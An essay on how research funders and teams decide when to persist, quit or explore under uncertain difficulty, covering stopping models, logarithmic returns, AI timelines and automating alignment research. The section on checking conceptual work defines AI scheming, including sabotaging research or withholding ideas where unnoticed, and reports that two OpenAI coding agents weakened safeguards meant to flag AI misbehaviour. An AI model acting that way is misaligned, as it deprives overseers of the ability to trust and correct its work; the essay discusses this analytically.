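If finishing will cost $10 million and σ is also $10 million, the funder should continue as long as the expected benefit is above about $3 million. If σ is $20 million, it should continue even if the expected benefit is minus $10 million, because the benefit may turn out to be much higher than estimated, and the funder would cancel the project before incurring such a loss. The benefit can be negative when, for example, a new technology would replace an existing one and might be worse.

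This leniency shrinks as the remaining cost falls. Suppose σ starts at $20 million, as before, and the funder expects a benefit of minus $8 million. The project qualifies at the start, when $10 million of spending remains. If the estimate is still minus $8 million when about $7.7 million remains, the funder should cancel. A long shot like this must therefore go better than expected to keep its funding.

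Weitzman and colleagues applied the rule to the US government's 1980 decision on whether to spend $10 billion on a few full-size plants to learn what it would cost to make liquid fuel from coal. They estimated that the fuel would cost $44 a barrel, when oil cost $30. Their estimate had a standard deviation of $10, and the programme would remove that uncertainty. On their figures, a government that had to commit in advance should go ahead only if it expected the fuel to be at least $2.50 a barrel cheaper than oil. With the option of stopping, it could start even if it expected the fuel to cost up to $11 a barrel more than oil.

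The estimated gap was $14, so the case for starting depended on how much oil prices would rise. Under a range of plausible forecasts, Weitzman and colleagues favoured starting, provided that the government would stop if the results were bad or even if they left its expectations unchanged. Oil prices collapsed in the mid-1980s.

The model also covers a choice between two options, such as a coal-fired and a nuclear power station. More research is most worthwhile when the two look equally good, since a little new information could change the decision. If one option is far ahead, the funder should take it without more research. Where the funder can choose the order of the stages, Roberts and Weitzman start with the stages that remove the most uncertainty per dollar, which is close to Steinhardt's rule. For example, wind-tunnel tests on small models can reveal a lot about a new aircraft at a small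 fraction of its cost.

This approach has limits for speculative research because Roberts and Weitzman assume that small amounts of information change the funder's estimate by small amounts. They say their analysis doesn't cover projects with sudden breakthroughs, but progress in a field whose decisive step is unknown may depend on one. The two-stage example still applies, but only if somebody can name an early stage that would be informative.

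### When a failure may mean that the problem is hard

Most teams have several approaches, and a failure on one can change what they should think of the others. The economist Nicholas Wu models this in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026). A solver begins with no approaches and can come up with a new one at any time for a fixed cost. Each approach is either valid or flawed, independently of the rest, and the solver can't tell which. The problem is either easy or hard. Work on a valid approach leads to success at a steady rate, which is higher if the problem is easy, while work on a flawed approach never leads to success. The solver has a fixed amount of effort to divide among its approaches and prefers to succeed sooner.

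If the solver knows how hard the problem is, it should give every approach the same amount of work and never return to one it has left. Failure on one approach is then no evidence about any other, so a new approach always looks as promising as the last one did at the start.

That changes when the difficulty is unknown. Suppose each approach has a 50% chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A year's work on a valid approach succeeds 90% of the time if the problem is easy and 10% of the time if it is hard. If a team spends a year on approach A without success, the chance that A is valid falls to 33%, and the chance that the problem is hard rises to 63%. If the team then spends a year on B, also without success, the chance that the problem is hard rises to 75%. The chance that A is valid also rises, to 38%, even though the team has done no further work on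 it, because a fruitless year is weak evidence against an approach when the problem is hard.

The case for returning to A is stronger now because a completely new approach looks much less promising than it did. The chance that a new approach would succeed in its first year has fallen from about 20% to 15%. The chance that another year on A would succeed has also fallen, but only from 6.0% to 5.6%, because even a valid approach is slow on a hard problem. The team should return to A once the advantage of a new approach no longer outweighs the effort of starting one.

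Wu proves that the best policy follows a series of rising thresholds. The solver works on the first approach up to a certain amount of effort, then starts a second and brings it up to the same amount. It then works on both equally until they reach a higher threshold before starting a third. In one of Wu's examples, a valid approach takes half a unit of time on average if the problem is easy and one unit if it is hard. The solver works on the first approach until time 1.06 and on the second until 2.12, then returns briefly to both until 2.25 before starting the third.

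The policy always favours the approaches that have had the least work so far, so a team using it should record which approaches it dropped and how much effort it put into each.

Wu also finds that if hard problems are slow but never impossible, the solver keeps starting new approaches until it succeeds. After long enough without success, it concludes that all its existing approaches are probably flawed. But a flawed approach would fail whether the problem was easy or hard, so its failure is no evidence about the difficulty. The solver's estimate of the difficulty therefore drifts back to its initial value, at which the solver was willing to start an approach. If hard problems are impossible, the solver starts only a limited number of approaches.

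This only weakly supports persisting indefinitely. The model's solver pays for new approaches but not for time spent working, whereas a laboratory has to pay salaries while its estimates drift. The main model also has an unlimited supply of new approaches, each as promising as the first. Wu notes that when approaches differ in promise, the solver will try the best ones first and may return to them later, even if it knows how hard the problem is, because the remaining ones are worse. The model also leaves out the possibility of returning to an old approach when better tools or data arrive, as researchers do.

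In an extension of the model, an investor pays an entrepreneur a share of the value of a success. Both want success as soon as possible, but the entrepreneur alone bears the cost of coming up with new approaches and gets only part of the reward. The entrepreneur therefore tries too few approaches and stays too long with each. A scientist who would lose a year of publications by retraining may do the same. Among the contracts Wu analyses, if both sides know how hard the problem is, the investor should offer a larger share for an early success, because an approach started early can succeed at any time afterwards. If they don't know, both grow more pessimistic as time passes, and the investor may need to raise the share later to keep the entrepreneur exploring.

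### How people and laboratories decide

Evidence on quitting is scarce because abandoned projects seldom leave records. *Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2018) studies an exception, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet and archives every version of every proposal, including abandoned ones. The 16,091 proposals in the study averaged between three and four versions. The organisation published 24% of them, and almost 40% never went beyond the first version. Proposals that reached a fifth version had a less than 10% chance of being abandoned at that point.

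Ganglmair and colleagues fitted a model in which a proposal either can or can't win a consensus, and its authors gradually find out which by revising it. They estimated that about 60% of proposals could have won a consensus but only about a third of those led to a publication, so around 40% of all proposals were workable ideas that their authors abandoned. Each revision of a workable proposal had about a 17% chance of producing a breakthrough.

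In the model, the chance that a proposal is workable follows the formula above, with revisions in place of time. It falls only from 60% to 55% after one unsuccessful round, and to 37% after five. Authors who gave up after one version had therefore learned very little from its lack of success, and in the model they quit mainly because continuing would have been too burdensome. But in the baseline model all authors start out equally confident, whereas some of those who quit early may have known that their idea was weak.

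Ganglmair and colleagues also used the fitted model to simulate authors who misjudge their chances, and found that overconfidence does more harm than pessimism. They also found that, for a fixed budget, subsidising revisions produced more output than raising the reward for success, but raising the reward did better once they counted the time authors put into bad ideas.

Some laboratories seem to choose quite well. In a large American programme to work out the shapes of proteins, laboratories had to decide every day which of a huge number of uncertain projects to give another trial. *Exploit or Explore?* finds that they considered what they would learn from a trial as well as its immediate prospects. In simulations where they ignored what they could learn, their output and citations were substantially lower. These laboratories ran similar trials repeatedly and could see whether each one had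 produced a structure, an advantage that speculative fields lack.

What a researcher should conclude from a failure also depends on which failures other people report. In *Decision-Making in Research Tasks with Sequential Testing*, Pfeiffer, Rand and Dreber (2009) used simulations and experiments to study tasks that researchers solve through a series of tests, choosing each one based on earlier results. Findings tended to become more reliable over time, but they found performance surprisingly inefficient in the experiments where participants could not publish every test. Perhaps people repeated failures they couldn't see, as can happen with unpublished dead ends.

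## How returns and timing work when the difficulty is unknown

The stopping rules in the previous section require a success rate, which a team can seldom estimate when its problem might take ten person-years or ten thousand. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to calculate with a range that wide. His method estimates how much each further year of work should raise the chance of a solution, and roughly what that year is worth. The best time to do the work is harder to determine, and depends on whether there is a deadline, how much more people will know later, and whether AI systems will be able to take over the work.

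### A range in place of an estimate

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt contrasts building an economical fusion reactor with giving every child a laptop. Both are hard, but people could estimate the cost of the laptops, whereas they don't know the cost of the reactor even to within a factor of ten. The model gives such a problem a fixed difficulty D and assumes that spending on it yields nothing until the total reaches D, when the problem is fully solved.

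Cotton-Barratt suggests a test for not knowing the order of magnitude of D: no tenfold range, such as 10 to 100 person-years, should hold more than about 30% of the probability. The most convenient distribution of this kind is *log-uniform*, which means that D is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. On a logarithmic scale the probability forms a flat box. If the lowest plausible difficulty is x and the highest is y, the box is ln y − ln x wide, which is the same as ln(y/x). By the time the effort reaches z, it has covered ln(z/x) of that width, so the chance of success by then is

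ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

A range of 1 to 1,000 person-years is slightly too narrow for the 30% test but easy to work with. Over this range, each doubling of the total effort adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success (ln 2 / ln 1,000 ≈ 0.10), so going from 1 person-year to 2 adds as much as going from 500 to 1,000.

If a team has spent 100 person-years without success, it knows that D is more than 100. The remaining range is 100 to 1,000, and the chance that the next doubling succeeds is ln 2 / ln 10, or 30%. The long failure has tripled this chance, which sounds absurd. It happens because the model has a fixed upper limit of 1,000 person-years, so each failure concentrates the probability in the rest of the range.

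The result changes a great deal if the problem may have no solution. Imagine 600 problems, half of them insoluble and the other 300 spread evenly over the three tenfold ranges. After 100 person-years on each, researchers have solved 200. Only 100 of the 400 still open have a solution, so the chance that an open problem is soluble has fallen from 50% to 25%. Doubling the work on an open problem now has a 7.5% chance of solving it (25% of 30%), which is still better than the 5% chance for a doubling at the outset.

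But each doubling takes twice as many person-years as the last. If the problem is certain to be soluble, one more person-year has about a 2% chance of succeeding after 10 fruitless ones but only a 0.4% chance after 100. In the previous section, by contrast, the success rate was steady, so a workable route was as likely to succeed in its tenth year as in its first. Here, a team can grow more hopeful about the next doubling while growing less hopeful about the next year.

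The upper limit y is the weakest part of the model, because the person using it has to make it up. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. The chance of success from one more unit of effort is then α/z, where α is a number that says how quickly very high difficulties become unlikely. Each doubling of total effort has the same chance of success, 1 − 2^(−α), however many earlier doublings have failed. If α is 0.5, that chance is 29%, whether the effort so far is 100 person-years or 100,000. But a value for α is hard to justify, whereas most people can at least argue about an upper limit. The Pareto distribution also assumes that the problem is soluble.

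Neither distribution fits when people know something definite about a problem's difficulty. If a solution needs 1,000 person-years of routine work on top of an unknown amount of invention, its difficulty can't be below 1,000 and may well be close to it. If a slow but certain method would take 100,000, the probability concentrates there. The model also adds all effort into a single total. Ten teams on the same hopeless route raise z as fast as ten teams on different routes, but they make much less progress toward a solution. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that resources are not all alike but expects this to make little difference, which seems optimistic for a field where nobody knows which route works.

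### What another year of work is worth

Someone will eventually solve most soluble problems, so extra work now mainly brings the solution forward. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt first considers a funder that pays for all the research on a problem. It can spend a dollar on research today, or invest the dollar for a year at interest rate i and spend it then. Let B be the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, and let k/z be the chance that the dollar produces it. Research today is the better choice as long as kB/z is greater than i, so the funder should spend until its total reaches

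z = kB / i.

With interest at 3% and k at 1/15, that comes to about twice the yearly benefit. A k of 1/15 means roughly even odds of finding a solution before total effort grows a thousandfold.

When other people are also paying, the value of an extra dollar is approximately

pB / (R × ln(y/z)),

where R is what everyone now spends in a year and p is the chance of a solution by the time total effort reaches y. Cotton-Barratt tries this on fusion with deliberately rough numbers: $5 billion a year in spending, $1,000 billion a year in benefits, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending is 100 times what it is today. Each extra dollar then brings benefits of about $22.

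The return in that sum depends only weakly on the estimate of difficulty. If even odds of success required 10,000 times today's total instead of 100 times, the return would fall only from $22 to $11, because the logarithm of 10,000 is twice that of 100. A hundredfold error in B or R would change the return a hundredfold. So a funder can work with a rough estimate of how hard a problem is, provided that it might be fairly easy, but needs a more precise estimate of how likely a solution is to exist, because the return is proportional to p.

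The formula assumes that other funders won't change their plans in response to a new grant, but a grant can attract them or persuade them that the problem no longer needs their money. It also assumes that a late solution only delays the benefit. That is reasonable for fusion, but a way to make a dangerous technology safe may be worth very little if it arrives after the technology.

### Returns across a whole field

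Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *The law of logarithmic returns* that the output of a whole research field should also grow roughly with the logarithm of effort. For example, a field might have ten equally valuable problems, where the easiest takes one person-year and each of the others takes twice as long as the one before. Researchers who solve them in order finish one after 1 person-year, two after 3, three after 7, and all ten after 1,023. Every doubling of total effort therefore solves about one more problem. If effort grows exponentially, as it does when a field gets a fixed share of a growing economy, the field produces results at a constant rate.

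Historical evidence roughly fits this law. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued for it in 1978 after observing that first-rate discoveries accumulated steadily while the resources going into science grew exponentially. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has also risen roughly in a straight line despite exponentially growing resources. Cotton-Barratt was unaware of Rescher's work when he derived the law from a theoretical model, so the older data are something of a test of it. He accepts that it is unclear how much of the pattern in drug approvals is due to companies having used up the easy discoveries.

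The result depends on how many hard problems there are for each easy one. Suppose a field has one problem that takes 1 person-year, two that take 2 each, four that take 4 each, and so on. Researchers solve 1 problem after 1 person-year, 3 after 5, 7 after 21 and 15 after 85. Output now grows with the square root of effort, so four times the effort gives twice the results. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found a square-root pattern in young fields and a logarithmic one in mature fields. However, the study counted leading contributors, and their number may be a poor measure of progress.

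The choice of curve affects budgets. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the foundation Open Philanthropy treats the returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default but used a curve with more slowly diminishing returns for the charity evaluator GiveWell. Doubling total spending halves the value of the next dollar on a logarithmic curve, but only reduces it to about 77% of its previous value on the curve used for GiveWell.

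In a field looking for one decisive step, all of these curves may measure the wrong thing. They count solved problems as if each had roughly the same value. In early machine translation, such a count would not have measured progress on the few problems the goal depended on.

### Reasons to wait and reasons to start early

In a 2014 essay, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord considered when people should do work meant to reduce existential risks, which are threats of human extinction or of permanent damage on a similar scale. The main reason he gives for waiting is what he calls *nearsightedness*. The further away a danger is, the less anyone can tell about what form it will take or what would help. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe may learn that AI was not the greatest danger, that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers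 would have done the work anyway. This can happen even if she reasoned well, because she would have known more about what to work on if she had started later.

Other kinds of work gain from an early start. One is *course setting*, or finding out whether a field is heading in the wrong direction, because an early correction wastes less work. People and organisations also benefit from early *self-improvement*, such as a degree or better management, because they can use it for longer. *Growth* has the largest potential effect. Ord thinks an hour spent early on recruiting people to a cause might well produce a hundred hours of work later, which is about what growth of 20% a year gives over 25 years. He warns that a movement can grow so fast that it loses its values or collapses.

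The remaining reason is *serial depth*, the number of stages that must happen in order and that extra people can't shorten. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. If a research programme needs six stages of two years each, a funder that waits to start until five years before the deadline will complete only two of them, whether it hires ten people or a thousand.

Ord was less sure of serial depth than of anything else on the list, because the business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most. The history of innovation includes much longer gaps between a discovery and its use. In the TRACES study, nonmission research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation that used it. But such gaps don't prove that the stages in between had to take so long, since people may not have been in a hurry or may not yet have seen the connection.

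Ord concluded that people should devote more of the next decade to course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave more of the direct research to later decades. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately would have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much as later work. He offered no data for these guesses. He also allowed for some early direct research, because it can show whether a risk is credible, give the subject academic standing and help a movement recruit.

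Ord added another reason, which Cotton-Barratt had pointed out to him. If a field is growing and nobody knows when the danger will arrive, very little work will have been done if it arrives early, so each extra year of work will have made more difference. Suppose a field will have done 50 person-years of research if the danger comes in 5 years, and 5,000 if it comes in 25. With logarithmic returns, an extra person-year now is worth 100 times as much in the early case. Even if the early case has only a 5% chance and the late case 95%, the early case contributes about five times as much to the expected value of that person-year (0.05/50 compared with 0.95/5,000).

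This is a strong argument for direct work now, but only for work that could be finished in time. Research that needs 15 years of sequential steps can't help if the danger comes in five, so its value must come from scenarios where the danger comes later, when the field is large and one more person-year matters little.

### Ord's dates and the present

In a Future of Humanity Institute survey of 174 experts, the median year for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Among respondents from the "Top 100" researchers in AI, it was 2050. Ord estimated from these dates that 25 to 35 years remained before most of the risk.

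Twelve of those years have now passed. The decade that Ord wanted to weight towards course setting and growth ended in 2024, so by his timetable more people should now be doing direct research. The dates people plan around have changed too. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045 for its short, medium and long scenarios. These are dates for AI that does all AI research and development without people, which is not quite the milestone in the survey, but a date of 2040 would fall between the medium and long scenarios.

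Nearsightedness is also a weaker reason to wait than it was in 2014, because researchers can now experiment on systems that resemble the ones they worry about instead of having to imagine them. The arrival date also depends partly on what companies and governments decide. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that the company's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown by AI developers and for mandatory safety rules. A slowdown would especially help research with great serial depth, which more money cannot speed up.

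### Leaving an unfinished agenda to AI researchers

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that research needing decades can still be worth doing if very capable AI arrives within a few years, though people who expect such AI often conclude otherwise. If AI systems become able to do alignment research, people can tell them to continue an agenda that humans left incomplete. If no such agenda has been started in writing, people will have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Nesov therefore thinks it can be important to make as much partial progress as possible beforehand, especially in decision theory and agent foundations. Interpretability and control need this defence less because they are more likely to be useful soon.

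In Nesov's account, human research is valuable because it affects what AI systems work on, not because it adds to the total amount of effort. On Cotton-Barratt's model, adding to the total would be almost worthless, since one human year is very little next to the thousands of years' worth of work that AI systems might do. Nesov's argument also doesn't require believing there is a good chance that powerful AI will take decades to arrive.

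AI systems already do much research work, but mostly in short stretches. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much the company's researchers use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

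These are OpenAI's estimates of its own work, and the company cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents. The improvement is smaller than it looks if they began delegating easier tasks, and larger if they began delegating more ambitious ones. Either way, a day's programming is a much smaller task than a research agenda that has occupied people for years.

In mathematics, AI systems have gone much further. In 2026 they refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and, for three or more variables, the Jacobian conjecture, both of which had been open for decades. This is encouraging for Nesov's argument, but both questions were already precisely stated when the AI systems took them up. Agent foundations has few such questions, because its researchers are still working out the right definitions. Someone who wants to prepare the field for an AI researcher might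 contribute most by turning a vague worry into a precise problem, even if they make no progress on solving it.

### Who would choose the agenda

The first commenter to reply to Nesov's post argued that AI agents will work on an unfinished agenda only if somebody decides they should, and that a company that doesn't respect the agenda probably won't assign its agents to it. The commenter concluded that researchers with long-term projects should worry about their credibility and try to get wide agreement on a theory of change. The commenter also recommended that they put off work that is mostly engineering until AI makes engineering cheap, and try to become the sort of expert a company would hire to supervise its agents.

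Another commenter thought this gave the companies too much importance. Several of them have plenty of computing power, and if even one sells access to its best model, outsiders can run whatever research they like. On this view, researchers should learn to use AI well instead of trying to win over executives.

Other people replied that companies might stop selling their best models, because of the risk of misuse or because they could earn more by keeping them. A model 90 days behind the best is nearly as good today, but it could be much worse if progress speeds up enough. Companies might also use most of their computing power for their own research. Usage at OpenAI gives some idea of what outsiders would need to spend. In October, the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, according to EconoTimes, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth.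 Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 and almost $6 million. A foundation could pay the lower figure for a few people, but an independent theorist with a small grant could not afford it.

### Whether the groundwork is the best use of the time

An unfinished agenda can also mislead the AI researchers who inherit it. If current work on agent foundations rests on a mistake, they could repeat it at great speed. One critic of Nesov suggested passing on less material of higher quality, perhaps about methods and verification. The same critic suspected motivated reasoning, since the argument supports theorists continuing what they were already doing. That suspicion is a fair reason to examine the argument carefully, but it doesn't show the argument is wrong.

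The critic's main objection was that time spent on theory could instead go to testing current systems or to policy. Short timelines probably make long-term research about ten times less useful, though that factor is a guess and would depend on estimates like the following. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI researchers become capable and trustworthy in time, and a 30% chance that whoever controls the computing power runs the agenda. Suppose also that human groundwork raises the agenda's chance of success by 10 percentage points if it is run. The groundwork is then worth 0.5 × 0.3 × 10, or 1.5 percentage points, so a project on current systems that adds 2 points directly would be better.

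If a company promised to run the agenda, raising the 30% to 90%, the groundwork would be worth 4.5 points. On these numbers, securing such a promise in an afternoon would do more good than years of additional theory, which supports the first commenter's advice about credibility.

Some groundwork is much harder to replace. A commenter pointed out that research on ageing consists largely of collecting data about slow processes, and that an AI will be able to do more with longer records. AI labour next decade cannot produce a twenty-year record if nobody has started collecting it. Running thousands of copies of an AI will also do little to shorten research made up of slow consecutive steps, unless each copy works faster too. People who expect to hand over their research to AI therefore have reason to begin with the work that needs calendar time.

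### Why conceptual work is hard to check

Handing over research is useful only if somebody can tell whether the results are good. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a measurement improved, such as a model's score on a test. In "normal science", which for Carlsmith includes mathematics, they ask whether an experiment was informative, a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can't rely on experiments or formal proofs and mostly just have to think, and humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement that way.

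A lot of alignment research is normal science, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating it. In agent foundations, a computer can check the proof of a theorem about agents, but not whether the theorem's definition of an agent fits the AI systems people will build. The unfinished agendas that Nesov most wants to pass on therefore include some of the work that is hardest to check.

Suppose an AI produces 100 proposals, of which 5 are good, and human reviewers accept 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. They accept 4 good proposals and about 28 bad ones, so only one accepted proposal in eight is good. If an experiment or a formal check cuts the acceptance rate for bad proposals to 1%, four in five accepted proposals are good. Producing ten times as many proposals of the same quality would not improve either proportion.

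Carlsmith recommends automating the empirical research first and using it to improve how people check everything else. One way to check research is to have AI systems help people evaluate it. Another is to study the AI that produced it, for example by testing whether a system that does good work on tasks people can check also does good work on tasks they can't. He is unsure how far the first method can go, and doubts that it would let typical online crowdworkers evaluate new work in string theory.

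All of this gets harder if the AI is *scheming*, or deliberately working against its overseers to gain power. A scheming system could sabotage its research or hold back good ideas, perhaps only where nobody would notice. Two of OpenAI's internal coding agents have already weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI, according to an October incident report that EconoTimes describes. This doesn't show that the agents were scheming, but agents that can weaken the checks on their own work need other kinds of checks.

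Carlsmith still thinks that people should try extremely hard to automate alignment research, because humans alone may be too slow. He argues that building an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts should be no harder, and may be much easier, than working out with human labour alone how to build a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person. His plan also needs time, money and computing power, and he says he has no clever answer if people fail to provide them.

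### Which arrival date to plan for

Cotton-Barratt's hedging argument suggests that people should concentrate on scenarios in which AI arrives soon, because less work will have been done by then. Forethought thinks this is incomplete, because people deciding where to direct their effort need to know both the probability of each scenario and their *leverage* in it, which is how much good they can do if it happens. For work meant to prevent AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. How good that future would be may also depend on when AI arrives.

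Two of the note's contributors estimated how good the future is likely to be by multiplying four probabilities: that nobody seizes extreme power, that no other catastrophe occurs, that the people in charge have good enough values, and that society then reflects well and its members reach good bargains. The first contributor's results were 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, and the second's were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Their estimates for 2027 differ about fivefold, mainly because one gives good enough values a 57% chance and the other 16%. Both rate 2035 highest, ahead of 2027 by 29% and 54% respectively. The first contributor's probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16 rather than 0.14, which narrows the lead of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75%.

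In these estimates, the main drawback of an early date is the risk that a few people seize power during a sudden advance, while the main drawback of a late date is that authoritarian governments, particularly China's, would probably have more influence.

Preferring the 2027 scenario therefore makes sense only for someone who could reduce the risk of takeover roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in it as in the 2035 scenario. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately plausibly could. Funders probably couldn't, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two, so they should plan for something closer to 2035. If the effective altruism community grows at the 10% to 25% a year that the note reports, its resources would also be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. For work on making the future better if AI does not take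 over, the note tentatively recommends planning for dates such as 2045.

The decision depends on how likely each scenario is as well as on leverage. Someone who thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027 would have to be about 2.6 to 3.1 times as effective in the earlier scenario to give it priority. Forethought says the estimates could easily have put the earlier scenario first if the model had been slightly different or the exercise had been done on another day. The contributors had expected later dates to lead to a better future until they took China's likely influence into account.

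The advice is awkward for people who do long-term theoretical research. They are often experienced enough to start at once, which Forethought considers a reason to work on the short scenario, but their research is unlikely to be finished by 2027. They can switch to work that will be finished by then, or accept that they are working for the later scenarios. Their present research can matter in the short scenario only if Nesov's argument is right, a company is willing to run their agenda, and there is some way to check the results.

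## Models and experiments on exploratory and targeted search

Researchers have to divide their time between using the best approach they know and looking for a better one. In 1991 the organisation theorist James March described this as a trade-off between *exploitation*, using and refining what already works, and *exploration*, trying things whose value nobody knows yet. An organisation that only explores spends its resources on many experiments and never gets good at anything, while one that only exploits gets steadily better at something second-rate. March thought that organisations tend to exploit too much, because the returns are surer and come sooner.

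March's distinction between exploration and exploitation differs from the one between exploratory and targeted work. A team seeking a cure for one disease is exploring when it tests a compound nobody has tried, and a mathematician working purely out of curiosity is exploiting when applying a favourite technique to another problem.

Economists often model the trade-off as a choice between slot machines. Suppose machine A pays out $1 on 60% of plays. Machine B pays out $1 on either 90% or 10% of plays. The two rates are equally likely, and the player doesn't know which is correct. Someone with a single play should choose A, which is worth 60 cents on average against 50 cents for B. Someone with ten plays would make $6 on average by staying with A, but about $6.90 by trying B once, continuing with B if it pays and switching to A if it doesn't. An experiment is more useful when there is more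 time left to use the result.

### Exploration in protein laboratories

*Exploit or Explore?*, by the economist Ran Zhuo, studies this problem in laboratories that had to choose every day among uncertain protein projects. The laboratories belonged to a $1.3 billion programme that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded from 2000 to 2015. The paper uses the programme's records of 961,260 trials on 335,553 proteins. Each trial was an attempt to work out one protein's structure, and only 1.6% succeeded. The laboratories tried 71% of the proteins only once and fewer than 4% more than ten times.

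Zhuo first reconstructed what the four largest laboratories could have believed at each date. They had used machine learning to predict which trials would work, so Zhuo trained similar models on the results available at the time. Zhuo then assumed that a laboratory ranks possible trials by adding a bonus for exploration to the expected payoff. For the j-th trial on a protein, the bonus is

√(θ/j),

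where θ measures how much the laboratory values exploring. The bonus is largest for an untried protein and has halved by the fourth trial. A further term lowers the ranking of projects that have lain idle. Zhuo estimated θ from the laboratories' actual choices and could reject the hypothesis that it was zero for all four. In simulations, this rule reproduced each laboratory's output to within 10%.

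Zhuo then reran the simulation from 2005 onward without the bonus. The four laboratories together tried 82% fewer proteins, published 51% fewer distinct structures and received 57% fewer citations. One laboratory produced as much as before in the first year but then fell steadily behind as it used up the good projects it already knew about.

These percentages depend on the model, because Zhuo had no real laboratory without exploration for comparison. The simulation removed the penalty for idle projects as well as the bonus, so the drop in output reflects both changes. The study is good evidence for trying many candidates when success is easy to recognise. But every protein was a legitimate target, so the study doesn't help much with deciding whether to aim at a particular goal.

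### Searching without a goal

A search may sometimes reach a hard goal sooner by ignoring it. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested this idea with simulated robots in mazes. Their program keeps a population of 250 small neural networks, each steering a robot for a fixed time. It scores the robots, makes slightly altered copies of the highest-scoring networks, discards low-scoring ones and repeats.

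The usual score is how close the robot is to the goal when time runs out. This fails in a maze with a dead end that stops just short of the goal. Robots that drive into the dead end get high scores, and so do their copies. Robots that start along the real route get low scores because that route first leads away from the goal, so the program discards them. Lehman and Stanley call such a problem *deceptive*. Dreyfus's man who climbs a tree to reach the moon faces the same problem.

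*Novelty search* changes only the score. The program compares the place where a robot stops with the stopping places of the other robots in the population and of an archive of earlier ones. The score is the average distance to the k nearest of these places:

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k,

where x is where the robot stopped, the μ's are its nearest neighbours, and "dist" is the squared distance. Suppose k is 2. A robot in a crowded dead end, with neighbours 1 and 3 units away, scores (1 + 9)/2 = 5. A robot in a corridor that few others have reached, with neighbours 10 and 20 units away, scores (100 + 400)/2 = 250. If a score is above a threshold, the robot joins the archive, so stopping in the same place will earn less in future. The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only to know when to stop.

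Lehman and Stanley ran the program with each score, and also with selection at random. They counted how many runs solved each maze:

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed an average of 18,274 tries, compared with 56,334 for search that rewarded closeness to the goal. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness was no better than choosing at random. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) found a similar pattern in two difficult mazes. Novelty search succeeded in 23 runs on one and 14 on the other, while rewarding closeness never solved either. Lehman and Stanley also used novelty search to evolve controllers for a simulated two-legged robot, which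 walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 when they rewarded distance.

### When novelty search fails

Novelty search did badly when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, because a robot could always find somewhere new to stop outside the maze without learning to get around an obstacle. Rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better in that maze, so novelty search's failure is not a reason to trust goal-based rewards.

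The success of novelty search also depends on how "new" is defined. When Lehman and Stanley counted two robots as different only if they stopped at different distances from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Under that definition, a robot in the dead end could count as the same as one far along the real route.

Kistemaker and Whiteson tested novelty search in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (2011), using a 100-by-100 grid on which the program had to move a point from one corner to the opposite one. When only that point's position counted as behaviour, the search took 63,440 tries on average. When the positions of three irrelevant points also counted, 29 of 70 runs had not finished after two million tries.

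They then treated pairs of squares as identical, as if they had folded the grid. When the fold ran along the diagonal from start to goal, it paired equally promising squares, and the average fell to 27,427 tries. Folding along the other diagonal made the start and the goal count as the same place, and only 6 of 70 runs succeeded.

The designer of a novelty search therefore has to know which differences matter for the goal, but not which direction leads to it. Even experts can get this wrong. In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013), novelty search beat the usual method at getting a group of robots to share a resource, but did significantly worse when it used a longer description of their behaviour.

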